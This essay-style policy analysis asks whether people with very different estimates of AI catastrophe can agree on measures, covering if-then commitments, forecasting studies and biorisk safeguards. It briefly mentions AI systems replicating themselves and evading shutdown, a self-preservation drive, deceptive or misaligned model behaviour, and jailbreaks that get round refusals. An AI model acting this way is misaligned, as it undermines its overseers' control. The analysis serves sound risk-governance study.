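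The Chinese government's objection is the clearest case of distrusting those who warn about AI without denying the risk. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, the government responded by attacking American motives. But its own documents treat an AI catastrophe as possible. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. An official safety framework also names loss of control as a risk.

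Objections about trust are partly about whether the measure would work. Critics told Olson of financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the organisation that Amodei suggested as an evaluator. The measure would be less tractable if those ties made evaluators lenient, and less enforceable if they made rivals refuse access. But some of these objections are about who should hold power, which is a question of values, and they would remain even if the evaluators were perfect. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but still didn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed a deliberate pace but objected to control by "a handful of entities".

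Amodei (2026) opposes a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So his opposition to stopping depends on his view of the risk as well as on feasibility.

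Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that, within a year, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Trump also worries about China, but he concludes that America mustn't slow down.

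### Kokotajlo and Erdil

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, records a debate in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. In such an explosion, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that they soon surpassed every human expert. Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, put the chance above 50%. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10–20%.

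The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had expected his guests, Erdil and Kokotajlo, to disagree more. Both thought that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that society needed a serious plan either way. They also agreed that America should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially.

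These positions fit the estimates well. If the chance of an explosion were the same in each of the next three years, Erdil's range would imply about 5% a year and Kokotajlo's estimate at least 21%. Waiting a year for better evidence, or for the public to understand the stakes, is therefore about four times as dangerous on Kokotajlo's view. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, which leaves plenty of time to pause later. Both men can support better relations with China now, because that doesn't require the same choice between acting now and waiting.

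The probabilities are only part of the explanation. The two also disagreed about how well advanced AIs would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current ones are mostly nice. And when Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo said he doesn't expect that, because his warning applies only if companies fail to slow down. His overall estimate therefore includes a judgment about whether people will adopt a remedy and whether it will help.

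### Opponents who agreed on measures

Kokotajlo had already found common ground with people who disagreed with him much more than Erdil did. In April 2025, he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly transforms the world. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

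Later that year Nicholas Carlini, another AI researcher, brought Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of *AI 2027* together and wrote a joint statement with them, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They jointly supported:

- research on alignment, and on ways to control AI systems that work even if alignment fails
- keeping current AIs from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres on their own
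- a legal duty on frontier developers to disclose their safety measures
- regular independent audits, both during training and at the end of it
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and for independent safety researchers
- government experts who can follow the industry and evaluate models
- a watch for companies that secretly use AI to make rapid advances in AI

They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They disagreed mainly about what they called strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. *AI 2027* argues that alignment will then be essential because other controls will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on those controls. They also expect self-improving AI to run into limits such as a shortage of real-world data, while *AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion.

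The statement is good evidence that people can agree on measures without agreeing on how dangerous AI is in the long run. But its authors differed less about the near future than their reputations suggest. Three of them had attended a workshop in July 2025 where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. All six thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030 at the time, and a year later he expected superintelligence in 2027. Audits and whistleblower laws, which may look like a sensible start to someone who expects strong AGI in five years, offer much less to someone who expects it in one.

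The list also leaves out every measure that would slow development. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such restrictions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. On the other side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic".

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Meta signed the same text as OpenAI and Musk's xAI, although its chief executive had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier.

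All of the accord's commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei could welcome the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and Trump could welcome it because it slowed nobody down. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A binding version would have to specify who audits whom and what happens after a failed audit, and the signatories might not agree on those terms.

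### If-then commitments

Making a measure conditional is another way to get people with different estimates to agree. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place", and a developer that can't provide the safeguard in time must delay. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

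His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Suppose a model can advise a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

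Karnofsky argues that people can accept this without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Those who expect the capability soon can also expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away, or will never come, can expect little to be required beyond the tests.

The decision rule shows why this works if the probability p is split into q, the chance that some model reaches the capability, and d, the chance of a catastrophe if one does. Suppose d is 5%, the safeguard's effect e is 0.2, the loss L is 10,000 and the safeguard's cost C is 50. Once a model has the capability, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 100, a net benefit of 50. A law that requires the safeguard at once is worth 100q − 50, because everyone pays for it whether or not a model reaches the capability. A law that requires it only when tests detect the capability is worth 50q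 − 1, if the tests cost 1.

| Chance that a model reaches the capability (q) | Safeguard required at once | Safeguard required if tests detect the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 44 |
| 10% | −40 | 4 |

The two people disagree about the unconditional law and agree about the conditional one. But the condition removes only q from the dispute. Someone who thinks even a very capable model would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe values the safeguard at 20 once it is needed. That is less than its cost of 50, so they should reject both laws. And if the safeguard removes 5% of the risk instead of 20%, it is worth only 25, so both people in the table should reject it, however near they think the danger is.

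Karnofsky recognises that it is hard to find out whether a safeguard works. Testers can try to extract dangerous help from a model and approve the safeguard only if they can't get any. But when he wrote, users could get around almost any model's restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve this problem by a given date. Anyone who obtains a model's weights may also be able to undo the training that makes it refuse.

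It is also hard to tell when the "if" condition has been met, because a model that seems harmless in a test may show the capability when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. Karnofsky suggests triggering the safeguard while the model is still some way short of the capability. That makes a late response less likely, but it brings back some of the original dispute, since people who think the danger is remote will object to taking on the burden early.

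Governments have widely adopted the idea, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A European code of practice from July 2025 asks developers to define levels of risk by what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan stating which precautions apply at which thresholds. New York passed a similar law. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

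Such different governments have adopted these rules that their spread supports Karnofsky's argument that the rules don't depend on a shared forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone agrees on the safeguards. Under California's law, developers write their own plans, so legislators could pass it without deciding which precautions would be enough. Google DeepMind's early framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but left the company to match them case by case.

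The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* exploits this gap by imagining a commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, and nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. Hindsight makes the argument easier than it should be. Nobody signed that commitment, and its wording is loose enough to count a harmless lie in a test. But the post does show that when a condition is met and there is no accepted safeguard, the only way to honour the commitment is to pause. People who signed because they thought a pause would never be necessary may then want to withdraw.

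### Which measures divide people by their estimates?

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% can't reasonably want all the same policies. If the loss from a catastrophe, L, is 10,000 and a measure removes a fifth of the risk, the measure is worth 20 to the first person and 1,980 to the second. Both should support it if it costs less than 20, but only the second should if it costs between 20 and 1,980. That range would include most serious restrictions on AI.

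Someone who puts the risk at 1% and doesn't give the distant future enormous weight might want rules against the worst accidents but oppose a long halt that delays cures for people alive today. The same person would accept the halt if they put the risk at 99%. Governments must also choose from thousands of possible laws, each with its own costs and side effects, so two people whose estimates differ this much would be very unlikely to agree on all of them.

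People with less extreme estimates have less to disagree about. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the figures that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned at about 10–25%. The measure above would be worth 200 at 10% and 500 at 25%. The paper also observes that all three continued to develop AI without slowing down. An estimate of at least 10% was therefore compatible with racing ahead in 2025 and with calling for a slower pace in 2026. They may have raced ahead largely because they believed a company could do more good by staying in the race than by leaving it, or because there was money to be made.

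Some research on experts suggests that beliefs about the danger affect policy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field compares them with sceptics of climate science, whose doubts delayed action on climate change. If the comparison holds, settling the dispute over the size of the risk would remove an important obstacle to policy. But the survey also divided experts into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. These views concern which measures would work as well as how large the risk is, so the experts' concern may not be a separate cause of the policies they support.

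Surveys of the public don't easily separate the two disputes either. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI is to lead to human extinction in the next decade or two, and whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. None of the four options fits the view that slowing down would be desirable but can't be done, which was Wachter's position in the slowdown dispute. A person who fears extinction and chooses "maintain the current rate" might doubt that a slowdown would work or might simply like the technology. A correlation between the two answers could therefore show that people who fear extinction are more likely to support a slower pace, but not how much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a slowdown would work.

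People who disagree about the risk disagree least about measures that cost little and don't slow anyone down. For instance, in the same month that Trump dismissed the fears about AI, his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Amodei applauded. Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and expertise within government also belong in this group. Commitments that apply only after a model passes a danger threshold can too, if people agree on the threshold and trust the safeguard.

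According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranks possible international agreements by how hard it would be to get governments to agree to them. He considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by joint testing of models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. Each would also sacrifice more progress than the one before, so estimates of the risk begin to matter further down the list. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept the ban on weapons as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. But the speed limit would delay benefits that both want, and only the person who puts the risk at 50% has an obvious reason to accept the delay.

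## Can a measure's effect be judged without judging the risk?

A legislator will often judge the risk p and the effect e from the same view of the technology, although the decision rule multiplies them as if she could settle each separately. If she thinks nobody knows how to control an advanced AI, she will expect a catastrophe, and for the same reason she will expect little from a law that tells companies to control theirs. Her argument about the law will then rest on the same claims about AI as her argument about the risk.

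### Three beliefs behind both numbers

The three beliefs that matter most here are about how hard alignment is, how soon advanced AI will arrive, and how many actors can build it. The table shows how p and e usually change when someone becomes more pessimistic about each. A technical safeguard here means something a developer adds to its own system, such as a training method or a monitor.

| Belief | Risk (p) | Effect of a technical safeguard | Effect of a national law | Effect of an international halt |
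|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | higher | lower | lower, if the law relies on safeguards | little change while the halt holds |
| Advanced AI will arrive soon | higher | usually lower | lower | lower, unless governments act fast |
| Many actors can build it | higher | lower | lower | lower |

If alignment is hard, more systems will end up with goals that nobody chose, so p rises. Safeguards that work on today's models will miss more of the failures that matter, and a law that requires those safeguards has the same weakness. A halt doesn't have this weakness, because nobody builds the system while the halt holds. The difficulty of alignment affects only how long the halt has to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise argues that an international agreement under which development continues, such as the Chips for Peace proposal, can avoid catastrophe only if alignment is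 tractable.

An early arrival leaves less time for research and legislation. Suppose a law takes three years to come into force and then removes 40% of the remaining danger. If the danger is spread evenly over the next ten years, the law is in force for 70% of it, so e is 0.28. If the danger is spread evenly over four years, the law is in force for only a quarter of it, so e is 0.10. A treaty would probably take longer than a law. But a late arrival also makes a halt harder to maintain, because the halt would have to last for decades while chips and algorithms improved.

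The number of developers has the largest effect on the arithmetic. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 6% with three developers and about 45% with 30. Now suppose a perfect safeguard or a perfect national law covers only the three leading developers. If there are no others, the risk disappears, so e is 1. If there are 30, the other 27 still create a risk of 42%, so e is less than 0.08. Enforcing a halt would also require finding and stopping all 30.

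### A pessimist and an optimist

Beliefs that raise p, the risk, also tend to lower e, the fraction of the risk a measure would remove, so the product of the two can vary much less than either. Suppose a rule makes every frontier developer use the best available safeguards. A pessimist who thinks alignment is very hard puts the risk at 80% and expects the rule to remove 2% of it, a reduction of 1.6 percentage points. An optimist puts the risk at 5% and expects the rule to remove 40% of it, a reduction of 2 percentage points.

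| | Risk (p) | Effect of the safeguard rule | Absolute reduction | Effect of a global halt | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Optimist | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 16 times the optimist's, but the optimist values the rule slightly more. If the loss L is 10,000, the rule is worth 160 to the pessimist and 200 to the optimist. They will vote the same way unless the rule costs between 160 and 200.

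Suppose the pessimist and the optimist both think governments would comply with a global halt well enough for it to remove half the risk. The halt is then worth 4,000 to the pessimist and 250 to the optimist, again a sixteenfold difference. If it costs 1,000, the pessimist votes for it and the optimist votes against it, although they agree completely about its effect.

The link between p and e also matters to a legislator who can't decide which of the two is right. If she gives each an even chance, her average p is 0.425 and her average e for the safeguard rule is 0.21, which multiply to a reduction of 0.089. That figure is wrong because it combines the pessimist's estimate of the danger with the optimist's estimate of the safeguard, and nobody holds both. She should instead average the two reductions, 0.016 and 0.020, to get 0.018. If the rule costs 300, she should reject it because it has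 an expected net loss of 120, but the wrong calculation would lead her to adopt it for a net benefit of about 590. She would do better to investigate how hard alignment is than to research p and e separately.

### What a quoted probability already assumes

A single risk estimate can also combine the two disputes, because it may already include the expected effect of a measure. Suppose the asteroid from the earlier comparison has a 10% chance of hitting Earth if nobody acts, and a deflection mission would succeed 95% of the time. A forecaster who expects the mission to go ahead can correctly estimate the risk at 0.5%. If a government cancelled the mission because that risk was low, the risk would rise to 10%.

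Forecasts about AI have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose two experts agree that the risk would be 40% if companies and governments did nothing more than they do today. One thinks society has a 90% chance of responding in time, and so puts the overall risk at 4%. The other thinks the chance is 25%, and puts the risk at 30%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about remedies, but the gap looks like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

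The expert who puts the risk at 4% may also be the law's strongest supporter. If that estimate assumes a licensing law will be passed, the risk without the law is 40%, and the law is worth 0.36 × 10,000 = 3,600. Anyone who took 4% as the risk without the law would conclude that no law could be worth more than 0.04 × 10,000 = 400.

Forecasters do mix judgements about policy into their estimates of the risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, in a Forecasting Research Institute study called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and three of those six gave policy responses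 as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly figured in the original estimate. Two participants who both said 21% might therefore have been assuming quite different policies.

James, a sceptic in the project, described a "warning paradox". His forecast was low partly because he expected the alarm of safety researchers, whose forecasts were high, to produce a response. If he persuaded them to relax, his own forecast would become too low.

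### Do experts' beliefs come in bundles?

The collaboration tested whether long discussion would bring the two groups closer together, and it barely did. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Among the questions that will be resolved by 2030, the one that would reduce disagreement most was whether evaluators would find AI able to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

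Most of the written disagreement concerned four things: when AI would become powerful enough, how often it would have goals that favoured killing everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and whether society would respond adequately. The first two match the beliefs about timing and alignment above, and the last is about remedies. The groups differed greatly on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But they gave similar chances of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

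Participants also estimated the risk assuming that certain events would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out the risk each answer implied if the event didn't happen. The last two columns show the share of the risk that seems to disappear, calculated from the group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk with / without | Sceptics: risk with / without | Share removed, concerned | Share removed, sceptics |
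|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% / 21.75% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 59% | 10% |
| AI regulation | 18% / 27.77% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 35% | 29% |
| US law requiring tests before deployment | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 23.82% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 92% | 0% |

The concerned group associated every event except the testing law with a larger proportional drop in risk than the sceptics did, unlike in the earlier example, where the pessimist expected less from a safeguard than the optimist. For those events, the two groups' absolute drops therefore differed by a larger factor than their values of p. For the pause, the absolute drop was 12.75 percentage points in the concerned group and 0.01 among the sceptics.

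However, the shares aren't estimates of e, because participants mostly answered by imagining the whole world in which the event had happened. A world that enforces a pause probably has more cooperative governments too, which would lower the risk by itself. Regulation could instead be a sign of higher risk, since governments might pass it only after AI had done something alarming. The groups were also tiny, and participants spent about ten minutes on most of these questions. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the pause, two would have become more worried, two less worried, and five wouldn't have changed their minds. The table is better evidence that people's views of risks and remedies are connected than of how much any measure would achieve.

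The row on alignment suggests that trust in theory is another shared cause. The concerned participants gave weight to arguments with many steps, so a theoretical solution would have reassured them greatly. The sceptics distrusted such arguments, whether the conclusion was disaster or safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether this difference would appear in other debates, and whether it comes from professional training or personality.

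All of this happened just after the release of GPT-4, and some of the underlying beliefs have since been tested. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

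Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is larger and more recent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of the participants, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

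Answers fell into the two camps. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (43% of the whole sample agreed), that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37%) and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%). Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation. Belief in a remedy, turning the AI off, therefore went together with beliefs about the danger. It also varied with what people wanted. Those who wanted AI better than the best human scientists "soon" gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted such AI gave it 1.8.

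But the beliefs in each bundle are only loosely correlated. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like survival) and believing in the off switch was −0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample thought that the risks are overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them.

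Field found a link between scepticism and unfamiliarity with safety research, but causation could run either way, because worried people have more reason to read that research. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and none of the passages clearly changed their minds. The survey included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and had no questions about particular laws or treaties, so it can't show how far the bundles extend to policy.

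### One theory and one remedy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take an extreme position on the link between risk and remedy. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives Yudkowsky's probability of doom as roughly 95–100% and that of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as 10–20%.

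The forum post *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book by stressing that its thesis is only about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with modern methods. The overall risk is therefore the chance that someone builds one multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone whatever its builders did, only measures that make building one less likely can help. Safety tests and better monitoring then have an r of about zero unless they stop the project, while a halt that everyone obeys has an r of about 1. So the theory that implies such a high risk also implies that almost nothing except a halt would reduce it.

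*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) builds on the book and proposes such a halt. Governments would postpone superintelligence until adequate protections existed, potentially for decades, and would build up to the full agreement in stages. The paper acknowledges that the world would lose some benefits of AI and that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course. It argues that racing ahead would be worse even for people who put the chance of extinction at "only" 10%.

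That argument is harder to make than the one for people who accept the book. Suppose a halt removes half the risk and costs 200, with L still at 10,000. Its net benefit is 4,550 if the risk is 95% and 300 if the risk is 10%, so it can still be worth having at the lower risk. But someone who puts the risk at 10% may also think that alignment is manageable. If safeguards would remove 40% of the risk at a cost of 50, their net benefit is 350, which is more than the halt's. A reader who accepts the book's theory can't make that comparison, because they think the safeguards would achieve nothing.

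A Lawfare review argues that the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. An optimistic answer to the first would lower p and raise e for safeguards, so the halt would lose much of its appeal. The second mainly affects p. The third is partly the baseline problem again, since a frightening accident might lead governments to act before anyone built a superintelligence.

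A reader could be completely confident in the theory and still doubt that governments would keep to a halt, so two readers who accept the book could disagree about k.

### What people can study whatever they think of the risk

A pessimist and an optimist can investigate a measure's compliance, evasion and direct burdens together without estimating p. They can count how many companies submitted the test results that a law requires, how many AI chips inspectors can't account for, and how many months a safety review added to a release. A government could also pay a team to try to hide a training run and see whether inspectors find it.

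Some of these facts still have to be projected into the future, which brings back the original disagreement. Compliance depends partly on how dangerous people believe AI to be, so figures from a calm year may underestimate compliance in the year after a disaster. A measure's drawbacks include lost benefits as well as paperwork, and someone who expects AI to cure major diseases within five years will see a year's delay as a much greater loss than someone who expects slow progress will.

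People can't judge a measure's tractability against future systems without a view of the technology. Researchers can test a safeguard on today's models, and everyone can accept the result. But an optimist will take a success as a sign that the safeguard will work later, while a pessimist will say that today's models are too weak to defeat it. People can also disagree about whether a finding should make them more or less worried. Eight of the 11 concerned participants told Rosenberg and colleagues that they would be more worried if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown. The other three would be less worried, in some cases because the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job. Judging backfire also requires a view of the technology, because anyone can count the developers who move abroad, but the danger they add there depends on how dangerous their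 systems are.

Knowing only k can be enough to decide some votes. If the danger is spread evenly over the work and only 30% of the work would comply, even a perfect safeguard can't make e larger than 0.3. For a measure that costs 200, with L at 10,000, the break-even probability is at least 200/(0.3 × 10,000), or 6.7%. A legislator who puts the risk at 5% should therefore reject the measure, even if she thinks alignment is easy.

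## How much would measures reduce the risk if they were carried out?

If everyone obeyed a measure and nobody reacted badly to it, its effect would depend only on its tractability, r. Few researchers have estimated r for a particular measure and a particular catastrophe. The most detailed forecasts concern epidemics that people might cause with the help of AI. For most other dangers, experts have either estimated the effect of a vaguely described effort or said only whether they expect a measure to help. Developers can measure how much a safeguard changes a model's test score, but it is hard to work out from that how many people the safeguard would protect.

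### Two measures against an engineered epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, but said it would be 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

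Most participants thought that no model would match the virologists until after 2030. But when Williams and colleagues ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, then, 1.5% was a better estimate than 0.3%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the annual risk if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert estimate was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% with two measures in place. One would require frontier models to have private weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The other would be a law in major economies requiring companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

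The two measures together therefore have an r of 0.85/1.25, or 68%. They also remove 89% of the risk that AI had added to the original 0.3% (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). So the median forecasts imply that these measures would almost cancel AI's contribution. These are ratios of group medians, though, and an individual expert's ratio could be quite different.

The 0.4% doesn't show how much each measure contributes. If each removed about 43% of the remaining risk, together they would remove 68%. The total would be the same if one removed 68% and the other did nothing. This matters because the measures have different drawbacks. Keeping weights private would deprive people of powerful models that they can run and modify themselves, while screening mainly burdens DNA companies and their customers. A legislator who could get most of the benefit from screening might not want to require private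 weights as well.

A screening law would also add less than it seems to, because many companies already screen. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives an expert estimate that 20% of orders for synthetic DNA go unscreened. The United States requires recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen, but it has no universal requirement. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists and former White House officials called for a mandatory rule in June 2026. Such a rule would change only about a fifth of orders, but an attacker would look for a company that doesn't screen.

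The effect of screening may not rise in proportion to compliance, either. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. If so, raising compliance from 30% to 60% would do little to reduce the risk, while raising it from 60% to 90% would do a lot.

### How much do these forecasts vary?

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled a narrower danger, an epidemic started deliberately by a lone attacker or a very small group. If AI could coach many more science graduates through the laboratory work and help plan an attack, Righetti's central estimate of the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.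 These numbers are similar to those of Williams and colleagues, but they aren't independent evidence, because Righetti worked on both studies.

The uncertainty about r may be much smaller than the uncertainty about the risk itself. Righetti's model multiplies several quantities, including the number of people who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities and other defences, and the share who would try. If screening halves the share who get past, the risk halves too, whether it started at 0.15% or at 13%. Two people whose estimates of the risk differ almost ninetyfold could therefore agree that r is 0.5. This assumes that the attackers whom screening stops are as dangerous as those it misses, which is doubtful, because the most skilled attackers are probably the best at evading it.

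Righetti's figures also allow a rough break-even calculation. Under the AI scenario, the central estimate is 14,000 expected deaths a year, and the bottom of the 90% range is 1,200. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If the two measures removed 68% of these deaths, they would be worth about $79 billion a year at the central estimate and about $7 billion at the bottom of the range. A legislator who accepts the 68% and expects the measures to cost $5 billion a year can therefore support them wherever in that range the risk lies. If she thinks losing open models would cost $30 billion a year, her support should depend on how large she thinks the risk is.

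### What a laboratory trial changed

The value of safeguards on AI models depends on how much the models help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

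Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the comparison is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from people with AI succeeding about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. Other results suggested that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

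The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So a model's ability to match virologists on a test, which experts had associated with a fivefold increase in risk, was poor evidence of what novices could do with it in a laboratory. But the trial used models from mid-2025. AI has advanced a great deal since, and a repeat with current models might find a much larger effect.

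How much AI helps attackers also limits what safeguards on models can achieve. If AI multiplies the risk by five, safeguards that removed all of its help would remove 80% of the risk. If it multiplies the risk by 1.4, they would remove only 29%. Screening doesn't have this limit, because it can also stop attackers who never use AI. Someone who comes to think AI helps attackers more should raise both p and the r of model safeguards. With alignment, by contrast, the beliefs that make people more worried usually also make them expect less from safeguards.

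In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. But people who know the laboratory work well misjudged the outcome of an eight-week trial badly, so their forecasts of how safeguards would affect an epidemic, which nobody can check against a result, deserve caution too.

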